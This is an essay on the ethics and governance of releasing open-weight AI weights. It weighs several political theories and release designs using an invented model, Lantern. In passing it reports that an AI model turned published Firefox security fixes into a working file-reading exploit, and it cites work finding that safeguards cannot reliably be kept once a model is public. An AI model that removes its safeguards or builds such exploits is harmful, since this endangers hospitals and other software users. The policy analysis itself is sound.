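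A majority may also care very little about the people who need a model most. Most voters are not dissidents and speak a language that companies already serve. Goodin recommends requiring supermajorities, which are larger than a simple majority, partly to protect minorities that would otherwise lose repeatedly. But a supermajority rule protects whoever prefers the default. Requiring two thirds of the votes for a ban makes the dissident safer and the hospital less safe, while requiring two thirds for a release does the reverse. Goodin also holds that even a democracy may not take away people's lives, liberty or property without due process. On that view, a majority could not simply vote to open the dissident's private files, though her rights would not settle how much danger the hospital must accept.

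The most common objection is that the public doesn't understand AI. Few voters know what a JavaScript engine is, let alone whether GLM-5.3 can break into one. Bachmann and colleagues accept this and suggest either giving people time to learn and discuss, or letting advocacy groups and regulators with technical knowledge represent the public. But technical knowledge doesn't settle how much risk a hospital should bear so that a school can have a free tutor.

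Testing can't settle how much a harm should count, so the public could decide that and leave experts to estimate the chance of harm, which a vote can't change. In the earlier example, a release brings 120 units of benefit and might cause 2,000 units of harm. If the only alternative is to keep the model closed for good, publishing is worthwhile when the chance of harm is below 6%. If people decide after discussion that harm to patients should count twice as much, the harm rises to 4,000 units and the threshold falls to 3%. If experts put the chance at 4%, publishing is worthwhile under the original weighting but not under the new one.

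Experts should establish what a model can do, how easily people can remove its safeguards and how quickly hospitals can repair their systems. The public can decide how much risk is acceptable, whose needs come first and how long it is willing to wait for better evidence. If experts' estimates of a risk range from, say, 4% to 8%, the public can also decide how cautious to be, because that depends on which mistake it would rather make.

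## Release rules that people with different convictions could accept

People who care most about privacy and people who care most about the safety of hospitals may never agree on whether to release a model. Governments and developers with a model ready to publish still need a rule. An invented case helps show how far apart the views are and what rule people who hold them might all accept.

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Lantern and wants to publish its weights next week. Lantern is very good at finding software flaws but weak in biology, and a clinic could run it on a server it can afford. It is six months behind the best closed models. That lag is realistic, since Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 about that far behind.

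### What each view recommends

| View | What to do with Lantern | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Publish it now | The developer, unless a court finds that grave harm is likely |
| Equality | Publish it once the least protected hospitals have had help | A public body that puts the worst-off first |
| Non-domination | Publish it after a short period of early access on public terms | An authority bound by fixed rules, with a route of appeal |
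| Precaution | Offer it only as a hosted service for now | An authority independent of the developer, which has to make the case for release |
| Democratic procedure | Publish it only if it falls within a limit the public has set | A legislature sets the limit and an agency applies it |

A defender of liberty would let the developer publish Lantern by default, because it has many lawful uses and the state can punish criminals who misuse it. To stop publication, the state would have to persuade a court that grave harm was likely and that a ban would prevent it.

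An egalitarian first considers a rural hospital with no security staff. Publishing Lantern next week would give criminals a better tool, but the hospital has nobody to use its own copy, so it would probably be worse off until someone repairs its software. After that, it would benefit from a free model. The egalitarian therefore wants to delay the release and use public money to pay a firm to run Lantern for the hospital.

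Pettit's idea of non-domination counts against both keeping Lantern closed, which would leave the clinic at the developer's mercy, and releasing the weights at once, which would leave it at the mercy of strangers. Early access gives the clinic time to protect itself, and publishing the weights afterward ends its dependence on the developer. But a developer that can freely choose the early users has power over everyone who applies, so the terms of access must be public and someone other than the developer must hear appeals.

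The weak precautionary principle would allow the release after affordable tests, and the strong one would forbid it. Someone between the two would host Lantern for now, since it could still be released later. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take a related position in *Superintelligence Strategy*, arguing that states should keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists, much as they guard uranium, and protect the weights of the most advanced systems. Lantern is no longer among the most advanced, but it might still help someone attack a power grid, so their strategy favours caution but doesn't settle whether to release it.

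On the democratic view, the release of Lantern depends on whether a body that answers to the people at risk has heard from those abroad and said how much risk is acceptable. No rating of Lantern itself is needed. Until such a body exists, the developer should only host the model, a choice that others can reverse.

Most of these views would let the developer publish Lantern within a few months. They are further apart on who may give permission.

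### Three ways to decide when people disagree

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that reasonable people in a free society will always disagree about religion and how to live. He thought the state may still use its power over them, but that on the most basic political questions it owes them reasons they could all be expected to accept as free and equal citizens. Philosophers call this public justification. Patients' safety, privacy and fair access could justify a rule on Lantern, but a priest's belief that God forbids thinking machines or a company's wish to ruin a rival could not.

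Rawls's requirement that people give public reasons excludes bad reasons but doesn't rank the good ones. A hospital manager who wants a delay and a dissident who wants the weights released now are both giving public reasons. Rawls accepted that several answers can be reasonable and that citizens then have to vote. His approach limits how a government may defend its rule, but leaves many rules to choose from.

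Cass Sunstein noticed that people often agree on what to do without agreeing on why, and he called the results incompletely theorized agreements. One person may want to protect a rare plant because it could yield a medicine and another because God made it, and both can vote for the same law. For Lantern, a rule that gives defenders three months of early access before publication might win support in the same way. An egalitarian could accept it because it gives hospitals time to prepare, and a cautious person because it lets companies repair their software. Someone who puts liberty first could accept it because the delay is short and ends in publication.

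In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) similarly suggest that researchers concerned mainly with the injustices AI causes now and those concerned mainly with the dangers of more capable systems work on shared problems while keeping their own worldviews. Of about 3,500 papers, they classed 95% as disengaged from the other field and only 59 as attempts to bridge the two.

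Sunstein's kind of agreement breaks down when something happens that nobody planned for. Suppose the three months end and software companies have repaired few of the flaws. The cautious person thought the repairs were the point of the delay, so she wants more time. The defender of liberty accepted the delay only because it was short. They never settled what the three months were for, so they have no agreed basis for deciding whether to extend the delay.

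The third approach is for a decision-maker to admit that she doesn't know which moral view is right. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of it in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The decision-maker gives each view a probability, scores each option by each view's standards, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. The scores below are invented. Democratic procedure has no row because it concerns who decides, and the scores cover only outcomes.

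| View | Publish now | Early access, then publish | Keep hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Equality | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Non-domination | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Precaution | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Average, at 25% each | 5.25 | 7.75 | 3.5 |

Early access comes out ahead even though two of the four views prefer something else. The result is fairly stable. Publishing now comes out ahead only if she is at least about 59% sure of liberty, and keeping Lantern hosted only if she is at least about 64% sure of precaution, assuming she divides the remaining probability equally among the other three views.

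But the views have no common unit. A supporter of precaution might say that a catastrophe matters ten times as much as anything scored under the liberty view. Multiplying the precaution row by ten makes keeping Lantern hosted the winner, by 26 to 21.25. The decision-maker can prevent this by holding every view to the same range of scores, but doing so decides how much each view's concerns may count.

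### Changing one fact at a time

| View | Lantern could help start a pandemic | An equal model is already public | Defenders have had early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | **Keep closed** | Publish now | Publish now |
| Equality | **Keep closed** | **Publish now**, and help hospitals too | **Publish now**, if the repairs reached the weakest hospitals |
| Non-domination | **Keep closed**, under outside control | **Publish now** | **Publish now**, if the terms of access were fair |
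| Precaution | **Keep closed** | **Publish now** | **Publish now**, if tests find no other grave danger |
| Democratic procedure | Apply the limit | Apply the limit | Apply the limit |

Bold marks a verdict that has changed. The strong version of precaution is an exception to its row because it would forbid release in every column.

If a model could help someone carry out a serious biological attack, people with these different convictions come closer to agreeing that it should not be open to everyone. The defender of liberty can no longer rely on punishing the attacker afterwards, and the clinic can do its ordinary work with another model. The egalitarian expects a pandemic to do the most harm where there are fewest doctors. Pettit's followers would also want oversight of the company that keeps the model, because its power threatens everyone. Opinions on who should decide change too, since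 even the defender of liberty would now require permission before publication. The democratic procedure stays the same, but almost any limit would rule out releasing this model, and many more countries would have a claim to be heard.

This variant is plausible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in OpenAI's 2025 test of practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Answering questions is much easier than making a pathogen, but someone has to check that Lantern is weak in biology. AISI warns that its hacking results don't show what else a model can do.

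People who favor precaution change their position most if an equal model is already public. Publishing Lantern then adds little risk, and withholding it can no longer keep the ability out of criminals' hands. But the two models must really be equal, including in the hardware they need. An amateur who can run Lantern on one server gets little from a rival that needs 64 accelerators.

Early access changes the verdicts only if it leads to repairs. According to Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026 the company had told the maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had repaired 75. Several asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

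A fix can also help attackers before it helps users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe tests in which GLM-5.3 studied fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet released in an update to its Firefox browser. With about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaws and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The method worked on six recent versions of Firefox. A head start for defenders should therefore last until hospitals have installed the fixes.

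### What evidence could settle

One way to sort these disagreements is to imagine that everyone knows all the facts. Suppose they know that publishing Lantern next week would lead to three more break-ins at hospitals and keep forty dissidents out of prison. People who still disagree about whether to publish it are disagreeing about values.

But much of the public argument is about facts. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders have the advantage because there are far more of them, they have more chips, and they can check software before releasing it. He adds that the outcome depends on who adopts the new tools and how fast. Researchers can measure adoption, and the 75 repairs out of 530 are an early sign that having the tools is not enough.

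In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who supports open models, revisits his view of their risks as evidence starts to arrive. In the autumn he had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, and that people who predicted severe harm from open models had made a claim that events could disprove. A rush of serious flaws and reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October". At the end of the month he wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He also admitted that he should have defined "fine", by which he meant a costly and turbulent period in which companies learn to secure their software. Counting attacks would not settle that part of the argument, because someone else could accept the same forecast and call it a disaster.

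The evidence people ask for also depends on what they fear. Farahany, a legal scholar, reports a colleague's view that people worried mainly about biased models will want open models, because outsiders can inspect the weights, while people worried about catastrophe will want closed ones. The colleague thinks there is too little evidence for either policy and proposes that companies report actual harms, as drug makers report side effects. Commey lists what each party needs to know. A developer should find out what its model can do after malicious retraining and which attackers could get a substitute model. A regulator also needs to know whether it can enforce a rule abroad and whether the rule would leave a few companies in control.

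No report of this kind could settle how many break-ins a government should accept in exchange for a dissident's freedom, whether the developer or the state should carry the burden of proof, or whether a company's power to cut off a clinic's access to a model is objectionable if the company never uses it.

### Five designs in working detail

*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness based on how safe a developer can show its model to be. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model is above a danger threshold but valuable to science, researchers could apply for approval to download it, much as they do for medical records from UK Biobank. Others could use it in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can experiment without getting the weights. AI safety institutes would lead work on thresholds and test methods, with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, and governments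 would enforce the rules. If Lantern were in the restricted tier, the clinic would have trouble downloading it, because downloads are for researchers with credentials and the clinic only wants to protect itself.

In a shorter article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain why they want common standards. They recall that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss and tested a deliberately dangerous version of it before release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Those models may have been just as safe, but outsiders had to rely on the companies' word.

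Under *structured access*, the developer keeps the weights and chooses the users. Anthropic does this with Mythos. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a similar OpenAI programme, whose approved users include security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. O'Shei thinks the restriction is sensible but objects that it leaves out the independent programmers who maintain the free software these companies depend on.

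In a staged release, Lantern's developer might offer a hosted version in January, let approved organisations run the model on their own machines in March, and publish the weights in May. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends staged release because it gives society more time to prepare. Releasing in stages is useful only if someone can stop the next stage. The developer should therefore say before January what would make it stop, such as evidence that users had attacked real systems with the hosted version.

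*Early access for defenders* is a temporary form of structured access that ends with publication. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments during its two-week delay. Axios reports that the company also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. That partly answers O'Shei's objection, since maintainers get the results without having to qualify for access to the model. If Anthropic's experience is a guide, maintainers may need help with repairs even more than with finding the flaws.

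The best length for the waiting period depends on how soon attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. Suppose each month of waiting deprives Lantern's users of 4 units of benefit and prevents 10 units of harm, provided attackers still have no equal model at the end of that month. If they have a 20% chance of getting one each month, the fourth month is just worthwhile because it prevents an expected 4.1 units of harm (10 × 0.8⁴), but the fifth is not because it prevents only 3.3. At 50%, only the first month is worthwhile, and at 70% none is. In Commey's more detailed model, the best waiting period also shrinks to zero as attackers find substitutes faster, if waiting achieves only a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the choice of length as a game in which the developer commits to a period and attackers and defenders respond. It criticises existing safety frameworks for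 covering whether to release a model but not when.

A readiness rule would allow open release once society has prepared for the misuse a model makes possible. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* compares the danger a release creates with society's ability to absorb it. The danger depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it enables them to do. The same model can therefore be too dangerous to release in January and acceptable in June, if society has become more resilient in between.

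Legislators could measure the three kinds of preparation that Bernardi and colleagues describe. Police can make attacks harder to attempt, software companies can make them less likely to succeed, and hospitals can limit the damage with backup systems. For example, a legislature might let the developer publish Lantern once 80% of hospitals install urgent software repairs within 30 days.

Such a rule has two weaknesses. First, a hospital that never updates its software could keep Lantern from everybody else, so the wait needs a time limit. Second, waiting until society is ready may delay something that would help it prepare. According to the framework, publishing weights can make society more resilient, because defenders everywhere can then adapt the model to their own systems.

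| Design | Who sets the threshold | Who tests | Who may appeal | When someone reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers, in *Beyond the Binary* | Safety institutes, with outside experts | Developers and the institutes | Nobody named | No date given |
| Structured access, as with Mythos | The company | The company | Rejected applicants can reapply to the company | When the company chooses |
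| Staged release, as with GPT-2 | The developer | The developer and its partners | No outside appeal | Before each step |
| Early access, as with GLM-5.3 | The developer | The developer and its partners | No outside appeal | At the end of the period |
| Readiness, in the hospital example | A legislature | A safety institute tests the model, and a security agency checks hospitals | The developer and people at serious risk | Every three months, up to a maximum |

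### Whether tiers are neutral

Tiers sort models by test results, which appeals to people tired of the quarrel over open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* bases openness on demonstrated safety "rather than ideology or commercial pressure". But somebody still has to decide how much safety is enough, because no test can determine that. Suppose experts put the chance that Lantern contributes to a deadly attack on a hospital within a year at 0.5%. Lantern would be in the open tier if the limit were 1%, but in the restricted tier if it were 0.1%.

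The burden of proof is also a choice. When tests are inconclusive, as they often are, the developer can publish the model under a rule that requires proof of danger, but not under one that requires proof of safety. Tiers of this kind also rank models only by the harm they might do, though a legislature could just as well rank them by what the worst-off would lose without them. The three researchers seem to accept that they have taken a side, since they call the tiered system "a principled stance" in their conclusion.

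A rule can also be worded the same for all models and still exclude every open one. For example, the top tier might require developers to be able to suspend any user within an hour, which is possible for every hosted model but no open one. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, makes a charge of this kind against Anthropic, which opposes a general ban but wants every sufficiently capable model to pass safety tests. His headline adds that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". The charge is too strong if the rule is a test of dangerous abilities, because Lantern could pass such a test in biology. It would be fairer if the rule required safeguards to survive any retraining. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, wrote that no existing method could reliably stop people from getting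 round safeguards once a model was public.

*Beyond the Binary* asks whether some models will eventually fit no safe tier, "leaving most of the world without access to them". For those models, the top tier is a ban. A ban may be right, and under all four views that judge outcomes, the pandemic version of Lantern should stay closed. But a government that imposes a ban should defend it as one, even though a classification would be easier to defend.

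A practical way to tell the difference is to ask the authority what evidence would move a model down a tier. Seger and colleagues thought that some models would be too risky to open "at least initially", but might become safe as society grew more resilient. For the pandemic version, the authority might name faster vaccine production and reliable screening of synthetic DNA orders, which Özcan and colleagues want to strengthen. If it can name nothing, the restriction is permanent. A long enough delay has nearly the same effect. If the authority holds Lantern back for a year and other developers keep their pace, Lantern will be 18 months behind when it comes out.

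### Appeal and review

How soon an appeal must be heard depends on who brings it. A developer whose model the authority has refused can wait for a hearing, though it loses customers in the meantime. A clinic that the developer has denied early access needs an answer within days. A hospital that thinks the authority was wrong to approve Lantern must be heard before the model is published, because winning afterwards would be useless.

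The hospital's appeal therefore has to pause the release, and competitors could abuse that. The law could limit such appeals to people who face serious harm and have specific new evidence, and give the appeal body two weeks to decide. The developer also needs protection against a slow or hostile authority, such as binding deadlines and the free-speech safeguards that Vagle proposes.

The law must also specify what happens if the authority misses its deadline. A defender of liberty wants a missed deadline to count as permission, and a cautious person wants it to count as refusal. They could compromise by making the default depend on how dangerous the model is. A missed deadline would then allow publication of the original Lantern but not of the pandemic version. Each would give up having her rule apply to every model, but it would still apply in the case that matters most to her.

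Every refusal should expire after a fixed time, perhaps six months, unless the authority renews it with fresh evidence. The authority should review a refusal sooner if circumstances change, for example if someone publishes an equally capable model or the share of hospitals that have installed their security fixes rises sharply. Reviewing an approval can show whether the experts' forecast was right. If they expected three break-ins and hospitals report thirty, the legislature can lower the limit before the next developer applies.
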